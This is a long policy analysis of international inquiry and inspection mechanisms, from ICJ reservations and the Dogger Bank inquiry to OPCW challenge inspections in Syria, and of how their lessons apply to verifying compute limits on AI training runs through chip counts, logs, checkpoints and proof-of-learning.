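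The game also makes acceptance look easier than it is. Under reciprocity, neither state gains anything by accepting alone, so two governments that expect each other to decline can both rationally decline for decades. Even a small downside to accepting, such as a fight in parliament, can keep them from doing so. If that downside is 0.1 and the gain from mutual acceptance is 1, accepting is worthwhile only if a government thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the other will accept. Simultaneous declarations, or declarations that take effect only once a named rival has made one, would solve this problem.

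A declaration under Article 90 also applies to every other accepting state, whether friendly or rival. Suppose a government would gain 0.2 from mutual acceptance with each of ten friendly states but lose 3 from mutual acceptance with one rival. If it expects all eleven to accept, its total is 10 × 0.2 − 3 = −1, so it declines. It then has no mutual acceptance with the ten friendly states, even though both sides wanted it. The government would prefer to accept with an exception for the rival.

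### How an exception helps the other side

The International Court of Justice has decades of experience with such exceptions. Under the optional clause in its statute, a state may accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance towards any other state that accepts the same obligation. The drafters of Article 90 borrowed this wording. Many states attach conditions or exceptions, called reservations, to their acceptance. The United Kingdom, for example, excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth.

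Between two accepting states, the Court can hear only the disputes that both declarations cover. An exception that state A wrote to protect itself therefore also protects state B when A sues B.

In the Norwegian Loans case, Norway used France's own reservation to block France's claim. French investors held bonds that Norway and Norwegian banks had issued before the First World War. France maintained that the bonds promised payment in gold, while Norway was paying in paper kroner that had lost much of their value. France sued in 1955, but its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excluded matters within its national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Norway had made no such reservation, but it invoked France's and argued that the bonds were a matter for Norwegian law. In 1957 the Court agreed, by twelve votes to three, that it had no jurisdiction.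 It did not rule on whether a state may reserve the right to judge for itself which cases are excluded, because neither side had raised the point. Judge Hersch Lauterpacht thought that such a reservation made France's whole declaration void, since a state that decides the extent of its own obligation has not really accepted one. France dropped the wording in 1959.

The United States had a similar reservation and ran into the same trouble. In 1955 Bulgarian fighters shot down an Israeli airliner carrying American passengers, and the United States later took Bulgaria to the Court. Bulgaria invoked the American reservation to argue that the matter was within its own domestic jurisdiction. The United States withdrew the case in 1960.

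An exception for military data centres would probably be the most popular reservation to an AI commission. Suppose the United States accepted inquiries except at data centres that it considered military. If it later accused China of a secret training run, China could invoke the American exception by saying that the building was military, even if China's own declaration contained no exceptions. One building would be enough, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP fits in a single hall, which the state could transfer to the army.

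An independent panel could instead decide which sites are military. That would remove the easiest way to avoid examination, but the panel would need evidence about the site to rule, and the state made the exception in order to withhold that evidence. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so even an honest panel may find no clear answer. The Kerch Strait dispute shows how long the argument can take. The law of the sea convention lets states exclude disputes over military activities, and Russia relied on that exception when Ukraine sued over its captured ships. In May 2019 the tribunal provisionally sided with Ukraine on this point. In 2022 a different tribunal, hearing the main case, concluded that at least part of the clash had been military. By then more than three years had passed, whereas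 a training run takes weeks or months.

Drafters could limit the damage from a military exemption by exempting only the military information at a site rather than the whole site, or by making states list exempt buildings before any accusation. Either would be better than letting an accused state decide afterwards what is exempt. An exception for named rivals would be worse still, because the body could then examine disputes between friendly states but not those between the rivals it was needed for.

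### Does acceptance show good conduct, or cause it?

If accepting states behave better than others, it may be because acceptance restrains them or because well-behaved states find it easy to accept. Political scientists have debated which explanation fits Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement, which forbids members to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions without the Fund's approval. Article VIII is a fair parallel to an optional clause because a government may join the IMF under transitional arrangements and decide later when to accept the obligation.

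Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments, after allowing for economic conditions and other differences between countries. She attributed this to reputation, because a government that breaks a public legal commitment gives investors and other governments a reason to doubt its other promises.

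Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that the comparison was misleading because many of the governments that accepted had already changed their policies. The IMF's staff encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before accepting and to wait until they could keep the commitment. When von Stein used a statistical model that allowed for unmeasured reasons to accept, most of the apparent effect of the commitment disappeared. She concluded that the treaty did far more to screen governments than to constrain them.

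Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection was a problem but still found an effect. They matched accepting states with non-accepting states that had looked about equally likely to accept, and the accepting states complied more. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a government's private determination to keep its markets open. Von Stein's model is designed to correct for such hidden differences, but its results depend on assumptions about how those differences are distributed. Neither method can establish whether acceptance itself increases compliance without something close to a random choice of who accepts.

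Even if Simmons is right, her result may not carry over to AI. Banks and traders can see payment restrictions, and the IMF reports on them every year, so a government that broke its commitment could expect people to notice. A secret training run is harder to see, so reputation would restrain a government only if someone could discover the run.

Mali's case suggests that a state can accept the Commission's authority with very little risk of facing an inquiry. Mali is on the United Nations list of accepting states. The UN human rights office concluded that Malian troops and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura in March 2022. Mali's acceptance did not expose it to an inquiry into these killings, because a declaration gives the Commission automatic authority only in disputes between states, and Mali was fighting armed groups inside the country.

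Reciprocity makes acceptance an even weaker signal of a government's intentions. A government that plans to cheat can safely accept if it knows its main rivals will not, because the body cannot examine a rival's allegation unless both states have accepted. The government gets credit for openness and exposes itself only to states that are unlikely to accuse it. Acceptance is a stronger signal when a capable and suspicious rival has already accepted.

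Observers can also misread a state's refusal to accept inquiries. Suppose that 20 per cent of states plan to break an AI agreement and that 90 per cent of those states decline inquiries. If 60 per cent of honest states also decline, perhaps to protect their secrets, only 27 per cent of the states that decline are planning to cheat, which is not much more than the 20 per cent among all states. If only 5 per cent of honest states decline, the figure rises to 82 per cent. The Commission is closer to the first case, since 98 of the 174 parties to the protocol have not accepted and most of them are presumably not planning war crimes.

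So a refusal is informative only where an honest government would have had little reason to refuse. A technological leader with valuable secrets has such a reason, so its refusal proves little. It would be much more suspicious for a government to refuse an inquiry limited to one building, with good protection for its secrets, particularly if comparable states had agreed to the same terms.

### The more an inquiry reveals, the more it may cost

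The game treats b and c as separate numbers. Daley's main argument is that they are linked, because access that reassures one side may also help it spy. To check whether a training run stayed below a compute threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how fast the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for the security services.

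His historical example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections of suspicious tremors. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three a year and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The governments did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

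Scientific instruments could not settle whether three or seven inspections was the right number. In a hypothetical year with 70 ambiguous tremors, five of them secret tests, three inspections chosen at random would have a 20 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 42 per cent chance. Scientists can calculate these odds and improve them by picking the most suspicious tremors. But governments have to judge whether 20 per cent is enough to deter a cheat, and whether the extra 22 percentage points are worth four more visits by foreigners who may be spies.

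Domestic opponents of an agreement can exploit that judgment. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes the dispute over cavity decoupling, which muffles a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground hole. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on the geology and on whether a state could dig the hole unnoticed. Opponents of a test ban could assume the easiest conditions for cheating and reject any agreement that did not rule it out. Daley expects the same kind of dispute over compute thresholds, where a critic can always describe a training run spread across enough small sites to escape notice.

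These pressures can reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's politicians then demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better technology does not necessarily help, because software that is good at finding secret runs in power data is also good at finding other secrets there. A state also has to consider what a rival could learn from today's records with the software available in ten years.

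An inquiry body should suffer less from this than continuous monitoring, since it collects nothing until someone makes an allegation and can then confine itself to one event. But a rival might make an allegation just to get a look inside. And if an AI commission copied Article 90, it would share all the evidence with the parties, including the accuser.

Technical methods might make it possible to verify compliance without exposing secrets. For example, some chips might produce a cryptographic proof that a computation stayed below the threshold without revealing what the computation was. In the game, such methods lower c. The reluctant leader with b = 1 and c = 2 would accept if c fell below 1 and the proof was still convincing enough to keep b close to 1. Daley wants inspected states to be able to check for themselves what a monitor has collected, kept and passed on, and he cites recent work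 that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. But he warns that nobody has shown that such protections would work across a whole agreement against a major power's intelligence service.

Better cryptography would not be enough for some leaders. Part of c is the accidental loss of secrets, such as a model's design, and technical methods may greatly reduce that. But a government that believes a surprise lead would be decisive also wants to hide that a large run is under way, and an agreement that requires states to declare such runs is meant to reveal this.

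## Do inquiry bodies that need less consent do better?

Compared with the Commission, inquiry bodies that need less consent do more work and produce more findings. But they seldom enter the accused state, and their findings have rarely changed its behavior. The main procedures differ in who can start them and what the accused state can refuse.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Can the accused stop it? | Can the accused refuse entry? |
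|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc inquiry, as after the Dogger Bank | Both states together | Yes | Yes |
| Torture convention, Article 20 | The treaty's expert committee | Only by opting out when it joins | Yes |
| OSCE Moscow Mechanism | One state with five others behind it | No | In practice, yes |
| UN commission of inquiry | The UN Human Rights Council, by vote | Only by winning the vote | In practice, yes |
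| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any party to the treaty | Only if three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it | No |

### The Dogger Bank inquiry, 1904–05

The Dogger Bank inquiry depended entirely on consent, and it worked. On the night of 21 October 1904, the Russian squadron fired for ten to twelve minutes, killing two fishermen, wounding six and sinking a trawler. Some British newspapers called for war, but Russia was already at war with Japan and needed its fleet in the Pacific. According to *Churkin's promise* in The Conversation, Russia accepted an inquiry after Britain threatened to stop the fleet from leaving the Spanish port of Vigo. Both governments therefore had something to gain from an answer, and Russia had a strong reason to consent.

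Britain and Russia signed their agreement on 25 November. The Hague Convention limited commissions of inquiry to finding facts, but under the agreement, published in UK Treaty Series' *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904), the commissioners also had to determine where responsibility lay and how much blame each side's subjects deserved. *International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident* (2016) says the commission could also decide on punishment, but the declaration does not mention punishment. The five admirals decided by majority vote, and the two governments shared the commission's costs equally. Each government promised to supply evidence "to the utmost extent which they may find possible", which left each to judge what was possible.

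The commission met in Paris in January 1905, heard witnesses from both sides and reported on 26 February. According to the translated report in Choate's *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (1905), the commissioners all agreed that the fishing boats had done nothing hostile. A majority held that there had been no torpedo boats nearby, that opening fire was unjustifiable and that the Russian admiral was responsible. The Russian commissioner dissented. The report suggests that the flagship's lookouts may have mistaken the *Aurora*, a cruiser in their own fleet, for an attacker. Even with Russian officers testifying, the majority could not establish what the ships had been firing at or why they kept firing to port.

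The admirals also made the result easy for Russia to accept by declaring at the end that nothing in their findings discredited the Russian admiral's military qualities or his humanity. The Spectator (1905) nevertheless thought the report had placed responsibility where it belonged.

Russia paid £65,000, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* gives as about $300,000. But the inquiry's report may not be why it paid. *North Sea Commission*, a Press Association dispatch from Paris dated 14 February, reports that the Russian agents denied all blame while offering to compensate the victims. The inquiry probably helped more by giving both governments three months in which they did not have to fight.

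Few governments have since used such a commission. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists five reports, the last in 1962, all about incidents at sea. The facts in these cases were embarrassing but seldom secrets that mattered to national survival. A government would find it much harder to admit to a secret AI training run.

### The torture convention: bound unless they object

Under Article 20 of the Convention against Torture, an inquiry can begin without an accusation from another state. The treaty's committee of ten experts may act on reliable information that a state practises torture systematically. This information can come from governments, international organisations, charities or individuals, according to *Committee against Torture* in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. The committee first asks the state to respond. It can then appoint some of its members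 to conduct a confidential inquiry even if the state doesn't agree, but they need the state's agreement to visit.

The committee sends its findings to the state and may then publish a summary. It must consult the state first but does not need its permission, and in 1993 it published despite Turkey's objection. Under Article 90, by contrast, the accused can keep the Commission's findings secret.

Under Article 28 a state can opt out of all this, but only when it signs or joins. It can withdraw the opt-out at any time but cannot then reinstate it. The convention has 176 parties, and the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) records opt-outs by China, Israel and Pakistan, among others. Cuba has not opted out but insists on its prior consent to any inquiry. More than a dozen states have opted out, so roughly nine in ten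 parties are open to an inquiry, compared with 44 per cent for the Commission. The subject may explain part of that gap, since an army at war has more to fear from investigators than a police force does. But a state that does nothing is open to inquiry under the convention, whereas it has to actively accept the Commission's inquiries, and many governments probably never give the matter much thought.

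Whether a state accepts inquiries does not always show whether its intentions are good. Saint Lucia, a Caribbean island state, opted out when it joined the convention in February 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention against torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment*. Belarus withdrew its opt-out in 2001 and could not later restore it. The UN Committee against Torture's *Report of the Committee against Torture* (2024) contains a summary of an inquiry into the country.

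The committee has published the results of only about ten inquiries since the convention took effect in 1987. Two of them were about Egypt, which did not let the committee visit for either. Both times the committee concluded, mainly from the accounts of victims and human rights groups, that torture in Egypt was systematic. The second report came in 2017, two decades after the first, and its finding suggests that the first had achieved little.

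An AI agreement that included inquiries by default and let governments opt out would bring in many that have no strong view. It would be less likely to bring in China, the most important government, which has already opted out of inquiries under Article 20 of the Convention against Torture. Article 20 also requires signs that torture is systematic, which many separate testimonies can establish. A single undeclared training run would not meet a similar requirement.

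### The Moscow Mechanism: six states can start it

The 57 states of the OSCE, which include the United States and Russia but not China, have a procedure, agreed in Moscow in 1991, that the target state cannot block. A state with concerns about human rights in another state first asks it to invite experts. If the other state does not do so within ten days, the first can have up to three rapporteurs appointed with the support of at least five other states. If it considers the threat particularly serious, it can skip the request with the support of nine. The accused state may choose one of the rapporteurs, which gives it some reason to take part.

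States have used the mechanism more than a dozen times, but the accused state often keeps the investigators out. Turkmenistan in 2003 and Belarus in 2011 both refused entry to Emmanuel Decaux, a French law professor, who wrote his reports without visiting either country.

In March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 45 states invoked the mechanism with Ukraine's support. Russia declined to take part. Three law professors had about three weeks to examine the first five weeks of the war, and published their report in April. They found clear patterns of violations by Russian forces and some violations by Ukrainian forces, but acknowledged that they could not assess most individual incidents in detail. The Commission had offered its services to both countries that same month and received no reply.

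The mechanism thus gave up depth for speed and independence. It also spreads the political risk of making an accusation, because a small country that would not confront Russia alone can do so as one of 45 countries. It is less suited to AI, where an investigator usually needs to establish one particular event. A pattern of violations would emerge only if a state had hidden several training runs and left traces of most of them.

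### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the least consent from the accused state, which cannot refuse a challenge inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, can send inspectors to any site on that state's territory. It can do so with only twelve hours' notice, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for designers of AI agreements.

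The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 states, vote within twelve hours of receiving the request that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. By contrast, the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has never entered into force, would require at least 30 of 51 council members to approve an on-site inspection before it could begin.

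Once inspectors arrive, the accused state has up to 108 hours (four and a half days) to let them inside the perimeter. It may cover equipment and remove sensitive papers unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way. The delay is a bigger problem when the evidence is computer logs, which the state could delete in that time, than when it is a contaminated reactor.

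Nearly thirty years after the convention took effect, no state appears to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of breaking the treaty without requesting one. Ukraine accuses Russian troops of using riot-control agents as weapons, which the convention forbids. It has asked the OPCW for help with evidence from Ukrainian territory but has not requested an inspection in Russia.

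*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria over a chemical attack on the town of Douma. The legal argument is strong, but the proposal is less convincing as a way of finding weapons, because OPCW inspectors had visited the main target of the airstrikes, the Barzah research centre in Damascus, twice in 2017 and reported nothing inconsistent with Syria's obligations. The allies either had information that the inspectors lacked or were wrong about Barzah, and a third visit might not have settled which.

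A government that requests an inspection of another country takes a considerable risk. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious, and the accused can cite the official visit in its defence. The accuser also risks exposing its intelligence sources and provoking a counter-claim, as it would before the Commission. It can avoid these risks by making the accusation at a press conference instead.

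### Syria: who used the weapons?

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened airstrikes. Under OPCW supervision it gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Reports of further attacks soon followed, and three successive investigations, each with different powers, examined them.

The OPCW set up the first, its fact-finding mission, in 2014 with Syria's agreement. The mission could determine whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them. In about twenty cases, it concluded that chemical weapons had been used or probably had been. After an attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, it could not safely reach the town, but it interviewed survivors in a neighbouring country, tested samples from victims and the site, and found sarin or a substance like it.

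The UN Security Council voted unanimously in August 2015 to create the second body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, and Islamic State for two attacks with mustard agent. Chemists found that impurities in the Khan Shaykhun sarin matched samples from the stockpile Syria had surrendered, which pointed to government production. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed renewing the mandate three times in October and November 2017, and the mechanism closed.

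States that wanted to continue then bypassed the Security Council. In June 2018 a special conference of the convention's parties, where no state has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW assign responsibility itself. Syria refused to recognise the new attribution team or let it in, so the team relied on witnesses, samples, satellite images, flight data and the remains of munitions. In four reports between 2020 and 2024, it attributed five attacks to the Syrian air force and one to Islamic State.

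The team's first report concerned Ltamenah, a town in northern Syria where the Syrian air force had used sarin twice in March 2017. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that Syria must have either withheld some sarin in 2013 or started making it again. The OPCW called on Syria to declare the facilities involved. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the convention's parties suspended its voting rights. The Ltamenah report appeared three years after the attacks, and the team's report on Douma appeared almost five years after the attack there.

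The Douma investigation also drew criticism from two former OPCW employees, who publicly disputed the fact-finding mission's conclusion that chlorine had probably been used. Russia emphasized their objections. The attribution team re-examined the evidence and in 2023 reached the same conclusion as the mission, adding that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Specialists on an AI commission would be at least as likely to disagree, so the commission should decide in advance how to publish dissent.

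President Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors let the inspectors in. Syria had declared 23 sites in 2013, but OPCW (2026) now considers that more than 100 locations may have had some connection with the programme. Not all of them will turn out to have held weapons. Between March 2025 and April 2026, OPCW staff visited 20 of these locations, took 19 samples and collected about 6,000 documents. In January 2026 the new authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 further pages. The investigators had named the air force from outside the country, but they needed a change of government to learn where the rest of the programme might be.

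### UN commissions that work from outside

The 47-member UN Human Rights Council can create a commission of inquiry by majority vote, without the accused state's consent. These commissions have often had to work without entering the country.

North Korea refused to admit a UN commission of inquiry in 2013. The commission heard more than 80 witnesses at public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, and interviewed about 240 others in confidence. Many had escaped from the country, and some had been guards or prisoners in its camps. Satellite images confirmed that camps existed where witnesses said they were. In 2014 the commission concluded that the state was committing crimes against humanity. North Korea called the testimony fabricated, and the Security Council has never referred the case to the International Criminal Court.

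A commission on Israel and the Palestinian territories, which the council created in 2021, has faced a similar refusal from Israel. Its June 2026 report concluded that Israeli forces had deliberately targeted children in Gaza and presented this as evidence of genocidal intent. To prepare the report, the commission interviewed medical workers, who described a pattern of children with single gunshot wounds, and examined the photographs, videos, X-rays and CT scans they provided (Goswami, 2026). Israel called the report a "libellous sham".

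Such scans can establish an injury, and many similar injuries can make accident unlikely, but scans don't show who fired or what orders the soldiers had. The commission inferred intent largely from the number and similarity of the cases. Noah Weisbord, a law professor whom Goswami interviewed, thinks the report adds to the evidence but points out that the International Court of Justice sets a much higher standard for proving genocide. Military orders and drone footage would be more direct evidence either way, but Israel holds them, as it does in the World Central Kitchen case.

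Majority voting also lets powerful states escape scrutiny. In October 2022 the council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report on China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, even though the motion did not ask for an inquiry. The motion did not need China's consent, but it failed because enough other governments did not want to offend China. An AI body whose members voted on whether to investigate China or the United States would have the same problem.

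### Could a machine make the accusation?

If governments hesitate to accuse each other, measurements could trigger an inspection under an agreement instead. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) propose this in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence*, after analysing a database of arms control treaties at Uppsala University. They sorted 99 mechanisms for checking compliance, from 33 treaties dated 1959 to 2015, by who does the inspecting. The work grew out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

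In one model, the parties inspect each other. For example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every lorry that left. In the other two models, the inspectors work for an institution, either a new one created by the treaty or an existing one. Institutions carry out the inspections in only 4.9 per cent of the mechanisms in two-party treaties, compared with 47.4 per cent in treaties with more parties. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors do.

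These percentages would fit 3 of 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties and 18 of 38 in the others, so the second figure rests on a fairly small number of cases, and several may come from the same treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see strong precedent here for giving a multilateral AI treaty its own inspectors. Institutions are much more common in multilateral treaties than in two-party ones, but they account for slightly less than half of the multilateral mechanisms. The percentages also describe only how governments designed inspections, not which designs caught violations.

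The proposed AI organisation would have three parts. A permanent monitoring network would collect data on power use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any data companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others when an anomaly appeared or a state asked. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to make an accusation. The argument for the automatic trigger is that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful protector, as in Syria's case. This argument rests on the history of such cases, because the percentages don't measure why governments stay silent.

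The idea is promising, but the alarm threshold would need to be set carefully. Suppose a network checks 500 large data centres every month, or 6,000 readings a year, and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of them, leading to 60 unnecessary inspections a year. If two of the readings come from secret training runs and the network has a 90 per cent chance of catching each, only about 3 per cent of all inspections will find a violation. This might be tolerable, because inspections that happened somewhere in the world every week would be too routine to insult anyone. But they would be expensive, and each would give outsiders another look at a sensitive site.

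Hiring staff would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect AI inspection procedures to need continual revision, because AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work.

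An automatic trigger also requires consent. A state has to let someone install the meters, and it can disconnect them later, as some governments have done with nuclear inspectors' cameras.

### Which obstacle matters most?

The torture committee cannot open an inquiry into China, and most of the Commission's offers came to nothing, because the states concerned did not consent. Every party to the chemical weapons treaty has already consented to challenge inspections, but they have gone unused because no party has requested one. Ukraine likewise did not bring a case that it could have brought to the Commission in 2018. Giving experts or a group of states the right to start an inquiry, as the torture convention and the Moscow Mechanism do, has worked better than leaving it to one government.

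Once an inquiry has started, access matters more than consent to the inquiry. Investigators of Syria's attacks could gather evidence without entering the country because sarin leaves chemical traces and its victims can carry evidence across a border. A training run has no immediate victims, and the best evidence of it is in records that the developer controls. Former employees could testify, as escaped prisoners did to the North Korea commission, but a government can hide a run from most of a company's staff more easily than it can hide a prison camp from the prisoners. An AI commission without access would therefore probably learn less than these bodies did.

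Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest a partial remedy: making refusal to cooperate a violation in its own right. The other parties could then respond without waiting for investigators to prove that a secret run took place. This would help when investigators are denied access, but the parties would still have to act on the refusal. Syria openly defied the OPCW's demands for years, and the main penalty the organisation imposed was the loss of Syria's vote.

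## What could an inquiry establish about a training run?

If the accused state lets investigators in, they have to tie a training run to particular chips at a particular site between two dates to show that it took place. They can usually find out easily whether the state declared the run by looking up its declarations. The hardest thing to establish is how much compute the run used in total.

### Why counting chips is not enough

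The total depends on four quantities:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is always below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

If 10,000 H100 chips ran for 90 days, they ran for about 7.8 million seconds. An H100's peak is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure used in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for monitoring training. The chips would have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation and about 3.9 × 10²⁵ at 50 per cent. If the agreement's threshold is 2.5 × 10²⁵, the run exceeded it only if utilisation was above 32 per cent. Investigators could count every chip and confirm the dates from electricity records and still not know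 whether it did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives 40 per cent as an example for training, which would put the run over the threshold, and 20 per cent for a model in ordinary use, which would put it under. The investigators therefore need logs of the chips' utilisation and of what they were running.

A physical count is better at clearing a state. Three thousand H100s running at full speed for 90 days could have performed at most 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. But that maximum assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, which is the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for part of their training, so investigators who did not know the number format could clear a guilty state.

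The investigators can also estimate the computing used from the model's size and training data, using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The two methods often give different totals. Chips commonly repeat some calculations during training to save memory, so a developer might honestly report a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, in Scher and Thiergart's example, when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. At the same ratio, a run estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model would come to 3 × 10²⁵ on the chips, putting it below the threshold by one method and above it by the other. The agreement therefore has to specify which number counts. A dishonest developer could also claim that computing used to train a second, secret model went to repeated calculations.

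The total compute used in a building also doesn't show how many models were trained there. If the 10,000 chips did 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they may have trained one model above the threshold or two below it. A developer could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one stopped. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random parameters that inspectors can regenerate from a short code.

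If the chips belonged to a cloud company, the commission would also have to find out whether the company, its customer or the government was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties for this. Cloud companies and host governments should notice a violation sooner than foreign inspectors do, so if either fails to report it, that is some evidence of its involvement.

### What a finished run leaves behind

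| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead or disappear | What to preserve beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Number and type of chips on the day of the visit | The operator moves chips out before the visit | Serial numbers and a record of every transfer |
| Power records | When the site was busy, and roughly how busy | The operator uses its own generators or runs other work as cover | Readings from sealed meters |
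| Purchase records | How many chips the owner could have had | Front companies, forged invoices, smuggling | The manufacturers' own sales records |
| Cluster logs | Which jobs ran on which chips, and for how long | Administrators edit them, or the system overwrites them | Fingerprints of the logs, deposited daily with an outsider |
| Saved checkpoints | How the model developed during training | Staff delete them to free storage, or forge them | The checkpoints, the training data in order, and the settings |
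| Staff testimony | Who ordered the run, and why | Witnesses are loyal, frightened or forgetful | Staff lists and a safe way to contact investigators |
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment and power lines | The site is underground or looks like a factory | An archive of dated images |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the code, so a developer can deposit a log's fingerprint on the day it writes the log and keep the log secret. If investigators later obtain the log, they can check whether it has changed since then. This is probably the cheapest precaution in the table. It does not prove that the log was true when written, and it does not help if the developer starts depositing fingerprints only after an accusation.

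The accused state has less control over records that other people hold, such as a chipmaker's sales ledger or a satellite company's archive. Baker and colleagues would also ask data-centre suppliers, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips. They regard financial audits as useful but forgeable, though forgery is riskier where employees can report it safely. An odd explanation may also be a clue, and they give the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

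Staff are the most promising source for a commission that arrives late, because it can question them without installing equipment first. Large training runs have involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret project would employ fewer people, choose them for loyalty and watch them closely. It will need fewer still as AI takes over more of the engineering. Testimony can establish that a run took place and who ordered it, but few witnesses could remember whether utilisation was 30 or 35 per cent.

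### Re-running parts of the training

A checkpoint is a complete copy of a model's parameters at one moment in its training. Developers save checkpoints regularly so that a crash does not cost them the whole run. If they also keep the settings and the data in the order in which the model processed it, someone else can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and see whether the result is nearly the same. Jia and colleagues proposed this check in 2021, under the name proof-of-learning, as a way for developers to prove that a model was theirs. Shavit adapted it to verify rules on training:

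1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses the chip, copies the piece of the model in its memory and stores a fingerprint of that copy where the owner cannot change it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, consisting of the settings, the data in order and the checkpoints. The inspectors receive only fingerprints of these files.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints.
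4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to name the transcript of the run that produced it.
5. The developer loads that transcript into a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no connection to the outside world.
6. The inspectors pick several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and the cluster repeats the training between them. The result has to come within a small agreed distance of the saved checkpoint. It will not match exactly, because tiny differences between machines add up.
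7. If the transcript passes, the cluster works out whether the run kept to the rules and reports only the answer.

Inspectors can check a run by repeating only part of it. Suppose a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints, and the developer has forged 50 of them. Inspectors who repeat ten intervals at random have a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one forgery, and with 60 intervals the chance is about 96 per cent. On a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, repeating ten intervals would take a week and repeating 60 would take six weeks.

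An inquiry into one building would need to open very few chips. In Shavit's examples, each chip stores a fingerprint about once every ten days, so a chip that took part in a 90-day run would hold about nine. But chips that lacked the fingerprinting software during the run would hold none, and a commission could not add fingerprints later. The commission could still re-run parts of a transcript that the developer had kept, but it would have no independent proof that the transcript came from that run.

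Forged transcripts are the main weakness. Researchers soon found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning check, which was meant to catch model thieves. A state would be harder to catch, because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the training run. Shavit's best defence is to have the developer deposit fingerprints of its data and settings before training begins, when it cannot yet know which moments the chips will record. Inspectors can also keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. Shavit left finding a provably secure method to later researchers.

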